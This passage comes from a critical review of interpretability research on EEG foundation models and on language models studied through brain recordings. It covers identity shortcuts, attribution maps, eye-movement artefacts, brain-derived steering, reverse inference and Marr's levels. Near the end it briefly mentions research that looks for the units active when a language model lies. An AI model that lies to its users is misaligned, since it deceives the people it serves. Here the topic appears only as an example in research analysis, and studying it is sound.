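| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaBraM | 67–88% | −9 to −18 points | Under 0.5 points |
| CBraMod | 74–93% | −9 to −19 points | Under 0.5 points |
| REVE | 93–99% | About −1 to 0 points | Under 0.5 points |

LaBraM and CBraMod get some of their information about identity from the background, but they also have other sources. Without the background, a probe on LaBraM still identified 69% of the people in the arithmetic dataset, compared with 3% by guessing.

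This is only indirect evidence about shared directions. A direct test would find the directions that encode the steepness of the background and measure how much they overlap with those that encode identity. The two edits also differ in size, because removing the background flattens the whole spectrum, while removing the peaks changes much less. Cao and colleagues removed the alpha band and showed that such a mismatch can be badly misleading. Still, the models did not break down altogether, since removing the background changed their accuracy in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease by about three points at most. This is also mild evidence that they weren't using this part of a person's identity to make the diagnosis.

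Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had one small dataset for each combination of conditions, and that their edits show an association rather than a mechanism. They also can't say why REVE behaves differently from the other two models, because it differs from them in at least five ways. They argue that further recordings can't separate a fixed diagnosis from identity, and that researchers must check the model's features against independent physiological evidence. This is true of further recordings from the same people, but recruiting more people would help, because chance links between traits and diagnosis weaken as the group grows. It would help more if patients and controls had similar ages and medication and were recorded with the same equipment.

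### Tracing an output back to the electrodes

To use a probe, a researcher must already suspect a particular shortcut. Attribution methods don't require a suspect, because they score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does this by working backwards through the network:

1. The model processes a recording and produces a score, for example for "left hand". This score is the total relevance.
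2. Each unit in the last layer receives a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution to the score.
3. Each of those units divides its share among the units that feed into it, in the same way.
4. This continues until every electrode has a relevance score for every moment of the recording.

If unit i has activity a_i and connects to unit j with weight w_ij, its relevance is

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / (Σ_k a_k w_kj + ε) ] · R_j

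The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Apart from the little that ε and the network's own constants absorb, every layer's relevance adds up to the same total, which is the conservation rule:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j = the model's score

For example, suppose a forehead electrode reads 3 and an electrode over the motor cortex reads 1. Hidden unit A adds the two readings and gets 4. Unit B doubles the motor reading and gets 2. The score is 2A + B = 10, so A receives a relevance of 8 and B receives 2. A's relevance splits three to one, matching the two readings, so 6 goes to the forehead electrode and 2 to the motor electrode. All of B's relevance goes to the motor electrode. The final relevances are 6 for the forehead electrode and 4 for the motor electrode, which add up to the score of 10.

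Transformers also multiply one set of activities by another in their attention layers, which this formula doesn't cover. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the two factors.

### Eye movements in a motor-imagery task

*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to LaBraM. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people around him.

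The first test of the method was a task with a known answer, detecting heartbeats in EEG. LaBraM reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, and in every run the relevance was concentrated at a single electrode low on the back of the head, the one closest to the heart.

In a second check, they replaced the electrodes' signals with a constant, starting with the most relevant electrode, and measured how far the model's score moved towards neutral. The score moved 15.5 times as far as when they chose electrodes at random, and more than twice as far as when they ranked electrodes with a simpler attribution method. When they ranked electrodes using one average map for all recordings, like the maps in the paper's figures, the score moved only 7.6 times as far as with random electrodes, so the averaged maps are a rougher guide to any single decision. They ran this check only on the best of the fine-tuned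 copies.

For the main experiment, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used recordings of 106 people from PhysioNet, a public collection. A target appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the person clenched the fist on that side or imagined doing so. The researchers split the data by person and fine-tuned LaBraM five times. Two copies scored above 70% on new people, while the other three scored close to 50%. Relevance clustered around the eyes in the unsuccessful copies and further back, towards the temples, in the successful ones.

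Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful copies relied on people glancing at the target. But most people look towards a target similarly, so a model that had learned to detect gaze direction should have worked on new people too. These copies fitted their training data but failed on new people, so they may instead have memorised individual quirks in the large signals near the eyes, though the maps are compatible with either explanation.

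The successful copies are also suspect, because their most relevant electrodes are closer to brain areas for moving the eyes than to those for the hands. To test whether the copies relied on eye movements, the researchers trained 20 new copies on each of three sets of electrodes.

| Electrodes available | Average balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All 64 | 66.4% |
| Only the ten suspected electrodes | 63.5% |
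| All except those ten | 58.4% |

The ten electrodes alone do almost as well as the full set, so they pick up much of the useful signal. It is less clear what that signal is, because the electrodes also lie near the jaw muscles and activity from the hand areas spreads across the scalp. Removing ten other electrodes would have been a useful control, especially since the scores of individual copies varied widely.

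### When a map looks right

*Beyond Accuracy* provides stronger evidence that the PhysioNet recordings have a problem. The researchers compared six foundation models and a small conventional network, EEGNet, on ten datasets on topics including movement, sleep, memory and seizures. They split every dataset by person. One foundation model, BIOT, failed to learn most of the tasks, so they left it out of the later tests.

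In one of those tests, they zeroed the signal from the region that should matter for a task and, separately, from a control region. The networks lost an average of 9 to 15 points without the expected region and 3 to 8 without the control region. But for imagined movement in PhysioNet, all six remaining networks lost more without the control region, which included the forehead.

Some of the drop in performance came from the zeros themselves, which are an unusual input. BrainOmni lost 12 points on average when the researchers set the expected region to zero, but only 4 when they removed those electrodes from the input. In the four models that allow such removal, taking out most of the electrodes over the motor cortex lowered accuracy on imagined movement in PhysioNet by less than 3 points, although these models had started at 50 to 62% accuracy in choosing among four movements. The researchers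 attribute the small drop to eye movements, which an earlier study had found in the same recordings.

They also made attribution maps for EEGNet and five of the foundation models on five tasks. LRP failed on NeuroRVQ because the model's activations are so small that the formula divides by numbers close to zero, and relevance grew about a hundredfold with each block. The researchers used the simpler method for NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni.

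Most maps highlighted plausible areas, such as the centre of the scalp for movement and the back of the head for visual responses. But in a different motor-imagery dataset, the maps for three of the networks highlighted the front of the head as well as the centre, which is consistent with eye movements. A map can therefore look right while the model relies partly on an artefact. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that a plausible map is "necessary but not sufficient" for trustworthy decoding.

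Requiring a model's attribution map to highlight the expected brain region seems too strict. BrainOmni had the second-best accuracy (85%) at telling open eyes from closed ones, although its map was spread across the whole scalp. The attribution method, rather than the model, may have failed in this case. A model could also use a real brain signal in an unexpected place.

The maps probably look more reassuring than they should, because they include only correct answers from the most confident quarter of trials. The researchers also left out the PhysioNet movement data because of the eye movements, so nobody can tell whether the maps would have exposed the problem there.

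### Where, but not what

In the worked example, the forehead electrode has a relevance of 6 because it reads 3. Its relevance would be the same whether the 3 came from a glance, a blink or activity in the frontal lobe. The map also doesn't show how the model combined that reading with others, and averaging over time hides when the signal occurred.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM to predict how emotionally aroused people felt in virtual reality. Their maps highlighted electrodes near the top of the head, over areas that control movement. People reported their feelings with a thumb on a touchpad, so the model might have detected thumb movements, or that aroused people are more prepared to act. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because models that predicted how pleasant the experience felt did not show this pattern, although people used the same touchpad. Balanced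 accuracy was only about 55%, so this explanation is still a hypothesis that needs testing. The map for pleasantness was also ambiguous, because several highlighted electrodes lay near face and neck muscles and could have picked up smiles or frowns.

Experimenters can use new recordings to settle questions that a map leaves open. In the fist task, they could sometimes show the target on the side opposite the hand the person has to move. On those trials, a decoder that relies on the intended movement would still work, while one that relies on gaze would choose the wrong hand. They could also train a classifier on eye-tracking data alone to measure how well the task can be done without the brain signal.

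### Use in the clinic

Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the model is for. Eye movements are legitimate evidence of sleep stage, since rapid eye movements help define REM sleep. But a motor-imagery decoder that relies on eye movements would not help a paralysed person who can't move their eyes, and someone who can move them would be better off with a cheap eye tracker.

Before relying on a diagnostic model, a hospital should ask for its accuracy on new people, preferably from a hospital that contributed no training data. When a condition changes over time, Lin and colleagues recommend recording the same person in both states. For depression, that could mean recording before and after recovery, though the person's medication may also have changed. Attribution maps are most useful as a quick early warning. If most of the relevance lies around the eyes, someone should investigate, but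 the other tests are still needed when the relevance is in the expected places. Clinicians also need maps of the model's mistakes, which *Beyond Accuracy* leaves for future work.

### Privacy

The same traits that mislead a diagnostic model can identify the people whose data it was trained on. In the Alzheimer's dataset, a linear probe on REVE's internal activity picked the right person out of 65 about 99% of the time. If a hospital removes names and shares only a model's internal activity, the data may therefore not be anonymous, because anyone with a named recording of a patient could look for a match. This is a particular concern for decades-old clinical recordings, which developers already reuse, as Hanley and colleagues note.

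The 99% figure probably overstates the risk. Each person in that dataset had only one recording, so the probe may have identified people partly by how the cap fitted that day. Matching someone among thousands of people, years later and on different equipment, would be much harder. Lin and colleagues did not test this, or whether a model's weights alone could reveal whose recordings it was trained on.

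Concept erasure protects privacy only partly, because it removes only linear traces of identity. After Lin and colleagues erased identity from REVE's activity, a small neural network still recognised 56% of the people in the sleep dataset and 40% of those in the stress dataset. When a person's diagnosis is fixed, erasing identity also erases the diagnosis, so privacy conflicts directly with usefulness. Limits on who can use the data will probably have to provide most of the protection for people with a condition such as Alzheimer's disease.

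## Using brain recordings to label a language model's internal states

Some researchers use brain data to interpret ordinary language models, rather than interpreting models of brain data. They train a small adapter, usually a linear one, to connect the language model's internal states with brain recordings. Unlike brain-tuning, this leaves the language model unchanged. They then use the adapter to read those states or to find directions for steering the model, hoping to get labels based on something other than text.

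Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)*, proposed an early version of this method. They trained linear maps from four language models' states to recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. When a layer predicted a brain region well, they concluded that the two shared information, and they used what was already known about the region to identify what kind. They call this a "demultiplexer", a device that splits one combined signal into several, because a layer mixes many kinds of information and the brain handles some of them in different places and at different times.

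They also warned against reverse inference. A region that is active during inner speech may also be active during counting, so activity there doesn't show that someone was talking to themselves. They therefore interpreted a match between the model and a brain region only if the region's function was well studied, or if a known process explained the same part of the signal in the same experiment. Researchers have since matched smaller parts of a model to the brain, as Lepori did with sparse features.

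### From recordings to directions

*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) used brain recordings to steer a language model. The recordings came from *A synchronized multimodal neuroimaging dataset for studying brain language processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which includes MEG from 12 native Mandarin speakers as they listened to 60 stories, about six hours in total.

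Andric first measured how closely different parts of the head kept time with each other. For two sensors whose rhythms have phases φ₁ and φ₂, the phase-locking value is

PLV = | average over time of exp( i(φ₁ − φ₂) ) |

The phase-locking value of two signals is 1 if their phase difference stays constant and close to 0 if it drifts at random. Andric calculated it for pairs of sensors in overlapping two-second windows, using rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second, and compressed each window's values to 128 numbers.

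The next step was to get one pattern for each word. Each two-second window covers about five words, and the stories contain 52,269 words with a vocabulary of 9,153, so the average word occurs fewer than six times. Averaging the recorded windows for each word would have left a lot of noise, so Andric trained a ridge regression to predict each window's pattern from three features of the text: the word's frequency, its part of speech, and "embedding change", which is based on a GPT model's internal states. Andric then averaged the predictions for each word, first within each person and then across the 12 people, to produce an atlas in which every word has a position.

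Independent component analysis split the atlas into 20 axes. Andric named the main ones after the word labels they matched best: frequency, function words (such as "of") versus content words (such as "river"), nouns versus verbs, and animacy.

The adapter is another ridge regression, f(h) = Wh + b, which predicts a word's position on every axis from a language model's state h. In TinyLlama, a small open model, its predictions for new words correlated with the atlas at between 0.24 (function/content) and 0.62 (animacy). To steer along axis k, Andric took the corresponding row of W, scaled it to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the state at every position in the text:

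h′ = h + α·W_k / ‖W_k‖

The strength α ranged from −5 to 5, with 50 prompts and four generated texts per prompt at each strength.

### What the steering changed

The clearest result came from the frequency axis at TinyLlama's layer 11. Andric compared it with three other directions. One was derived from text in the standard way, as the difference between the model's average states for the 50 most frequent and 50 least frequent words. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to transcripts from people with aphasia.

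| Direction added | Shift in word frequency (d) | Shift in perplexity (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-derived frequency axis | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| Difference between frequent and rare words | 1.67 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Linear probe for word frequency | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Random direction | −0.02 (not significant) | Not reported |

Here d is the difference between two averages, divided by the spread of individual scores. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A lower value usually means more fluent text, though repetitive text can also have low perplexity. The brain-derived axis had a little over half the effect of the ordinary direction but improved perplexity significantly.

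Steering along the function/content axis worked in three small models. The adapter's own score shifted by 0.21 in TinyLlama, 0.44 in Qwen2-0.5B and 0.30 in GPT-2, though the shift in TinyLlama was in the opposite direction from the other two. The same adapter supplied the steering direction, so Andric treats this score only as a check that steering had an effect. The generated text is better evidence. Its ratio of function words to content words changed by 0.74 in TinyLlama and, in texts matched for perplexity, by 1.06 in Qwen. The frequency axis had no significant effect in GPT-2.

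*AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Andric tried neither prompting nor fine-tuning, though prompting the model to use common words would be an easy comparison to add.

### How much of the atlas comes from the brain

Steering can work without the directions having much to do with the brain. Let x̄(w) be the average text features in the windows for word w, and B the weights that the regression learned. Apart from a constant, the word's position in the atlas is

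a(w) = B·x̄(w)

The MEG recordings affect only B. Two nouns with the same average text features end up in the same position, even if listeners' brains responded to them quite differently.

Independent component analysis may remove much of what the weights B contribute, because it starts by rescaling the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a single set of weights produced the whole atlas and kept the text features x̄ distinct, the analysis would find the same axes in B·x̄ as in x̄, which contains no brain data. But Andric's procedure also fits separate weights to different subsets of the recordings, so the MEG data could still have some influence.

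Andric's own tests show how much the axes depend on the text features.

| Change to the inputs | Correlation with the original axes |
| --- | --- |
| Embedding change removed | 0.82–0.95 for the four main axes |
| Embedding change from word2vec, an older model, instead of GPT | 0.64–0.93 for the four main axes |
| Part of speech removed | Below 0.3 for the axes linked to part of speech |
| Word frequency removed | 0.19 for the frequency axis |

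The first two rows show that the axes don't come mainly from GPT. But the remaining inputs are also annotations of the text. Wang and colleagues calculated word frequencies from a corpus of Xinhua news, and experts tagged the parts of speech. Andric accepts that the frequency axis is "supervised rather than emergent" and doesn't treat the part-of-speech results as primary evidence.

Labels that weren't used to build the atlas correlate only weakly with its axes. Concreteness correlates with the animacy axis at −0.13. Ratings of a word's pleasantness and emotional arousal correlate with the frequency axis at 0.11 and 0.08. Each of these labels accounts for less than 2% of the variation between words, while word frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation along the frequency axis.

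The animacy axis is more promising because it still separated animate from inanimate words (d = 0.53) after Andric controlled for frequency, predictability and length. However, Andric did not control for part of speech, which is one of the atlas's inputs. The animacy labels came from software that tags parts of speech and names, so the axis may partly reflect grammatical category.

As a further check, Andric rebuilt the atlas from four people's recordings, using a measure of connectivity that is less easily distorted when several sensors pick up the same brain source. The rebuilt frequency axis correlated with the original at 0.74, but the other axes correlated with their originals at only about 0.35 to 0.48. Either those axes depend on how the brain signal is measured, or data from four people were not enough to recover them.

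Andric also looked for the three text features in fMRI recordings of the same people. When the analysis assumed that the blood response peaks after four seconds, embedding change and word frequency had small but significant effects, with average correlations of 0.089 and 0.082, compared with about 0.072 expected by chance. With the default peak of six seconds, only part of speech was significant. Andric calls this test exploratory. Even a stable result would show only that brains respond to these features of words, not that the atlas provides any information beyond them.

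### Andric's reply on circularity

Andric answers the objection that the axes "simply recover text statistics" by pointing to the linear probe in the steering table. The probe learned word frequency directly from text, but steering with it shifted word frequency in the wrong direction and made the output less fluent. Steering with the brain-derived axis had neither problem. Andric suggests that the brain data act as a "functional filter", picking out structure that affects the model's output and that a text probe misses. The brain-derived axis was also almost at right angles to the difference between frequent and rare words (cosine 0.01), which Andric takes as a sign that the two use different mechanisms.

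The reply shows that the brain-derived axis is not just a copy of either text direction. But a probe that steers the model opposite to the intended direction is a weak baseline, and the difference between frequent and rare words, which also needs no brain data, had the largest effect.

The right angle is also weak evidence, because regression and a difference of averages can give very different directions for the same property. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1, and their covariances with word frequency are 10 and 1. The difference of averages points roughly along (10, 1). Regression divides each covariance by the unit's variance, which gives (0.1, 1). The cosine between these two word-frequency directions is only 0.2.

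A better test would repeat the steering with two other atlases, one built from the text features alone and one from MEG recordings paired with the wrong stories, but Andric reports neither. If the axes from those atlases steered equally well, the real recordings would have contributed nothing useful. Such controls sometimes expose a problem. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes a decoder that connects fMRI to a frozen language model. Its output was much the same when the researchers replaced the scans with zeros, and it was slightly better at picking the next word from 100 candidates without the scans.

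Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026), in *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, avoid the circularity by predicting recorded brain activity directly. For each of 30 readers, they fitted a linear map from the states of Qwen 2.5 7B to the power of that reader's EEG at each word. In the highest frequency band, predictions and recordings had a rank correlation of 0.183. The correlation fell to 0.001 when they scrambled which recording went with which word, but only to 0.169 when they removed the effects of word frequency, length, position and predictability. The model's states therefore contain information about the EEG that those properties don't account for.

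Subramanian and colleagues tested whether these directions were stable over time and specific to each person, but they used pupil size for those tests instead of EEG. The EEG also covers the periods when a reader's eyes rested on each word, so eye movements may still contribute to the directions. Subramanian and colleagues did not try steering with the directions, but doing so would be a fairer test of brain-derived steering than steering with the frequency axis.

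### NeuroCogMap

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply a method from cognitive neuroscience to the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on language models. Neuroscientists use the method to divide the cortex into parcels, areas whose activity rises and falls together, and to work out what each parcel does from the tasks that activate it.

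They searched 5,683 papers about language models and collected 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and verification, along with matching test datasets. They ran the datasets through Gemma2-2B, a Google model, and grouped latents with similar responses into 270 parcels. Another language model then named each parcel from the examples that activated it most. None of these steps used brain recordings.

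Sun and colleagues tested the map by intervening on the model. Correct answers were less likely when they suppressed the parcels linked to a capability than when they suppressed unrelated parcels. They also compared parcel activity when the model refused harmful requests with activity when it complied. Strengthening the parcels associated with refusal and weakening those associated with compliance raised the model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. The parcels evidently affect behaviour, though a developer would also want to know whether the altered model refuses harmless requests.

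Sun and colleagues used brain recordings only afterwards, as a comparison. Using fMRI scans of eight people listening to stories, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the scans from parcel activity and tested it on one held-out story. Across ten language-related regions, its predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.407 on average, compared with 0.367 for the best alternative, which used Gemma's ordinary internal states. In a second dataset, from ten people doing a decision-making task, the parcels scored 0.355 and the best alternative 0.344.

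The advantage in the story data was statistically significant, but the test compared brain regions within a single story, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with other stories. The parcels may also have predicted better because there are only 270 of them. The ordinary states have 2,304 numbers, and a regression with that many inputs is more likely to fit noise. Sun and colleagues did not test 270 random groups of latents on the scans, which would have shown whether the grouping itself matters.

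They also used the scans to check the parcels' names. For each brain region, they compared a description based on earlier brain-imaging studies with the descriptions of the ten parcels that predicted the region best and the ten that predicted it worst. In most brain networks, the best predictors' descriptions were more similar to the region's. This is some support for the names, but the worst predictors may include parcels for things that rarely come up in stories, such as computer code. The evidence would be more convincing if a region's best predictors matched its description better than they matched those of other regions.

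Sun and colleagues do not claim that their parcels work like brain regions. A parcel is a set of latents that can be spread over many layers, with no location comparable to a place in the cortex. They add that a person and a model can do the same task in different ways. A person who recalls a detail from earlier in a story must have stored it, while a language model may still have the sentence in its input and can look it up.

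## What must be known about human cognition first

When Sun and colleagues used brain scans to check the names of their parcels, they relied on earlier studies of what each brain region does. Anyone who names part of a model by comparing it with a brain depends on such studies, and any errors in them carry over to the names. Some other kinds of interpretation require very little knowledge of the mind.

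### What each claim requires

| Claim | What the investigator must already know | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model relies on an artefact | How the recording works, and what else produces a signal in it | A decoder of imagined fist movements follows the eyes |
| An internal feature stands for some property | How to measure the property without the model, and what tends to occur with it | A latent in POYO+ stands for the direction of drifting stripes |
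| The model and the brain share a mechanism | How the brain does the task, step by step | A speech model and a listener pick out words in the same way |
| The model has learned a human value | What the value is, how people apply it to new cases, and which brain signals follow it | A model trained on neural reward signals prefers good answers to surprising ones |

Detecting an artefact requires the least knowledge of human cognition. Someone who suspects that a decoder relies on eye movements needs to know how eye movements appear in EEG, but not how people imagine clenching a fist. Naming a feature requires more. Freeman and colleagues could name latents for direction because experimenters had set the direction of the stripes.

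Researchers need a theory of how the brain does a task to establish that a model uses the same mechanism. They can often rule out a shared mechanism while knowing much less about the brain, as Toneva's group did in the word-length case.

The last claim is the most demanding. To certify that a model had learned honesty from brain recordings, a developer would first have to decide what honesty requires in cases such as when a literally true answer would mislead. They would then need a brain signal that tracks honesty rather than, say, familiarity, and evidence that the model applies what it learned to situations the recordings didn't cover. Neuroscience can help with only part of this. For example, people enjoy flattery, but brain recordings can't settle whether a model should learn to provide it.

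### Reverse inference

A researcher might name a language model latent "reward" because it predicts activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards. This relies on reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from observed brain activity, and which Toneva and Wehbe warned against. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack worked out how strongly such an inference supports its conclusion.

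In most brain-imaging experiments, researchers give people a task that involves some mental process and see which regions become active. Reasoning backwards from an active region to the process is a logical fallacy unless the region is active only when the process is happening. In one of Poldrack's examples, an fMRI study of rats, researchers found that the striatum was more active during pup suckling than after a dose of cocaine and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

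Such activity is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let C mean that the process is happening and A that the region is active. Then

P(C | A) = P(A | C)·P(C) / [ P(A | C)·P(C) + P(A | not C)·P(not C) ]

Suppose the region is active in 80% of cases with the process and 40% of cases without it, and that before looking at the scan a researcher gives the process a 30% chance. The probability after seeing the activity is

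0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

The scan has raised the probability from 30% to 46%, so the process is still more likely to be absent than present. The size of the increase depends on the Bayes factor, which here is the ratio of 80% to 40%, or 2. To reach 95% from the same starting point, the researcher would need a Bayes factor of about 44. A region active in 80% of cases with the process would then have to be active in fewer than 2% of cases without it.

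Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons, to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area implies that a person is processing language. A cube of tissue 20 millimetres wide was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the other 2,353 (8.5%). This gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which would raise a probability of 50% to 69%. By convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, so the result is weak even though Broca's area is one of the best-known language regions. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The figures are rough because they depend on which experiments researchers had chosen to run and enter in the database.

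A researcher can strengthen the inference by choosing a task that probably involves the process, or by looking at several regions together. If six independent regions each had a Bayes factor of 2, the combined factor would be 64, enough to raise a probability of 30% to about 96%. Brain regions tend to be active together, so the real gain would be smaller. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* takes this approach further by training decoders on many studies at once, which directly tests how well brain activity predicts the mental process.

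*When fixing problems kills personal development* describes a well-known failure of reverse inference. Many papers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, until other researchers found that physical or mental effort activates the same area without any conflict. Donoso's proposal to penalise unreliable reasoning steps would take its signal partly from this region. *When fixing problems kills personal development* also warns against concluding that every reverse inference is invalid. Under the formula, activity in a selective enough region would be strong evidence of a mental process.

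To name a latent "reward", a researcher has to link the latent to a brain region and then infer a mental process from activity in that region. Even if the latent tracked ventral striatum activity perfectly, the name would be no better supported than the reverse inference from striatal activity to reward, unless there was other evidence for it.

### Whether the categories are right

Using Bayes' rule to infer a mental process from brain activity (reverse inference) assumes that the process is a single thing. Poldrack argued that reliable reverse inference would need a detailed cognitive ontology, an agreed list of mental processes, and that existing databases were too coarse. BrainMap, for example, divided memory into explicit, implicit and working memory, but had one entry for attention and one for reasoning.

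"Attention" can mean picking out one voice at a party or staying alert on a long drive, and these may have little in common. In a transformer, the word refers to a calculation that determines how much each position in the input draws on the others. The shared name is not evidence that a model's attention corresponds to either human ability.

"Valuation" has a similar problem. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a theoretical paper on social status, notes that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is active when people compute value, but also when they think about themselves, make moral judgements or plan for the future. Several processes may share the region, or it may do one job that all of these tasks need and that has no everyday name. In the second case, a latent that matched the region perfectly would match none of the existing labels.

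Psychologists have long argued about whether recognition memory is one process or two. People sometimes remember seeing a particular word on a list and sometimes just know that it is familiar. Henson (2006) describes brain scans that appear to favour two processes, because two regions showed a qualitatively different pattern for the two kinds of answer. This is an example of forward inference, which, according to *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, works when one theory predicts that two tasks use the same processes and another predicts that they differ. It can show which theory fits better, but both may be wrong, and someone has to have thought of them first.

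When a latent is named by its correlation with a behavioral score, a wrong category and a poor latent can produce the same correlation. Suppose recognition memory consists of two independent processes that vary equally, and a researcher's memory score adds them together. A latent that follows one of the processes perfectly will correlate with the score at 1/√2, or about 0.71. So will a latent that follows the combined score with added noise of equal variance. To tell them apart, the researcher would need an experiment that changes one process without changing the other, which is hard to design without suspecting that there are two.

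Some neuroscientists would rather start from brain activity and derive new categories from it. Sparse autoencoders might help, since they don't need labels in advance. But a new category is only useful if it helps predict what people do, so researchers can't develop it from brain recordings alone.

### Marr's levels of analysis

Even with good categories, "the model matches the brain" can mean several things. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them using the example of a cash register.

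| Level | Question | Cash register | What a match between model and brain would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Adding numbers | Both produce the same output for the same input |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits, added from the right, carrying when a column passes nine | Both represent the information in the same way and transform it by the same steps |
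| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or a silicon chip | Corresponding parts do corresponding jobs |

Two systems can match at the computational level and differ below it. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer et al., 2017) gives the example of barn owls and gerbils, which both have to locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In the owl, nerve fibres delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts, and each neuron in a row responds when the two signals reach it together, so which neuron responds depends on the direction of the sound. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit.

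A brain score could easily miss this difference. Because the owl has neurons tuned to many directions, a weighted sum of their activity can reproduce almost any response that depends on direction, including that of a gerbil's neuron. A linear map from owl to gerbil might therefore score very well. A high score would show that both animals represent the direction of a sound, but not that they work it out in the same way.

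Brain scores are at best evidence about representations, which make up half of the algorithmic level. The other half is the steps that compute them. Moussa and Toneva's layer-by-layer tests of brain-tuned models come closer to revealing these steps, since they show the order in which information becomes readable, but they don't show how each layer computes it from the one before. A match at the implementation level is even further off, because an fMRI voxel averages over too many cells to be compared with a single artificial unit.

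He et al. think interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. They use deception as an example. Researchers can look for the units that are active when a model lies, but first they need a definition of lying that applies to an AI system and an account of what determines when it lies. Without these, they might mislabel units for fiction or ordinary mistakes as units for deception.

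### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Methods for revealing how a brain works are hard to test because nobody has the answer to compare their results with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next one. Its parts form a hierarchy, in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up the unit that does arithmetic.

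Earlier researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated the games as the behaviours to explain. They had complete, noise-free recordings and could change any part.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
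| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors are necessary for one game only | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Measure what each transistor responds to | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown have no direct connection with pixel brightness |
| Average the activity in each area | Areas have different rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
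| Test whether one area's past activity predicts another's | Several real connections, but also one between two parts of the decoder | The two parts of the decoder work independently |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but knowing about them explains little of how the chip computes |

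None of the methods recovered the processor's cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, or its hierarchy of parts. More data would not have helped, because the recordings were already complete.

Several of these methods closely resemble methods used to study AI models. Disabling a transistor is much like ablating a latent, and the result can be very misleading. Each of the 186 transistors does a simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happened to need and the other two didn't. A latent that matters for only one task in a test set could be equally general. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* made a similar point in 2014 with a story about a neuropsychologist who studies computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly discovers that the display needs the video card, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

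Jonas and Kording point out that a brain is not a processor, and that their results may not carry over to brains. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as addition. Knowing that chips contain adders would have helped them even more, they say, because they could then have searched for one.

Krakauer and colleagues object that the games hardly counted as behaviour, because the recordings covered only ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing. They don't think a full game with a human player would have been enough either, because the researchers had no hypothesis about what the chip was for. They argue that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game itself, including how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip meets those requirements.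 This seems right, though they did not try it on the chip.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, reply by defining success more precisely. Under their definition, understanding a circuit requires a short program that can find the smallest set of changes that would make the circuit behave in a specified new way. The length limit rules out storing a copy of the whole circuit and trying every change. They prove that no program can do this for every circuit, but show that it is possible for some simple ones.

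This test doesn't require naming the circuit's parts, so it avoids the dispute over categories. Krakauer and colleagues would probably not accept it, because they insist that knowing how to change a system is different from understanding it. For AI safety, the ability to make small, predictable changes might be enough. But the definition still requires someone to specify the new behaviour, which is difficult when the behaviour is "be fair" rather than "stop responding to this drug".

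Researchers who study models of brain data can test their methods on a system with a known answer, as the microprocessor study did. Strawa did this with an artificial model that had built-in maps. They could also plant a known feature in simulated brain recordings, train a decoder on the recordings, and check whether a sparse autoencoder finds the feature and whether the labelling procedure names it correctly.

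### Where names can be checked

Names are easiest to check in early vision and hearing, where experimenters control the stimulus and decades of recordings show how these brain areas are organised. Strawa's audit of TRIBE v2 relied on this knowledge.

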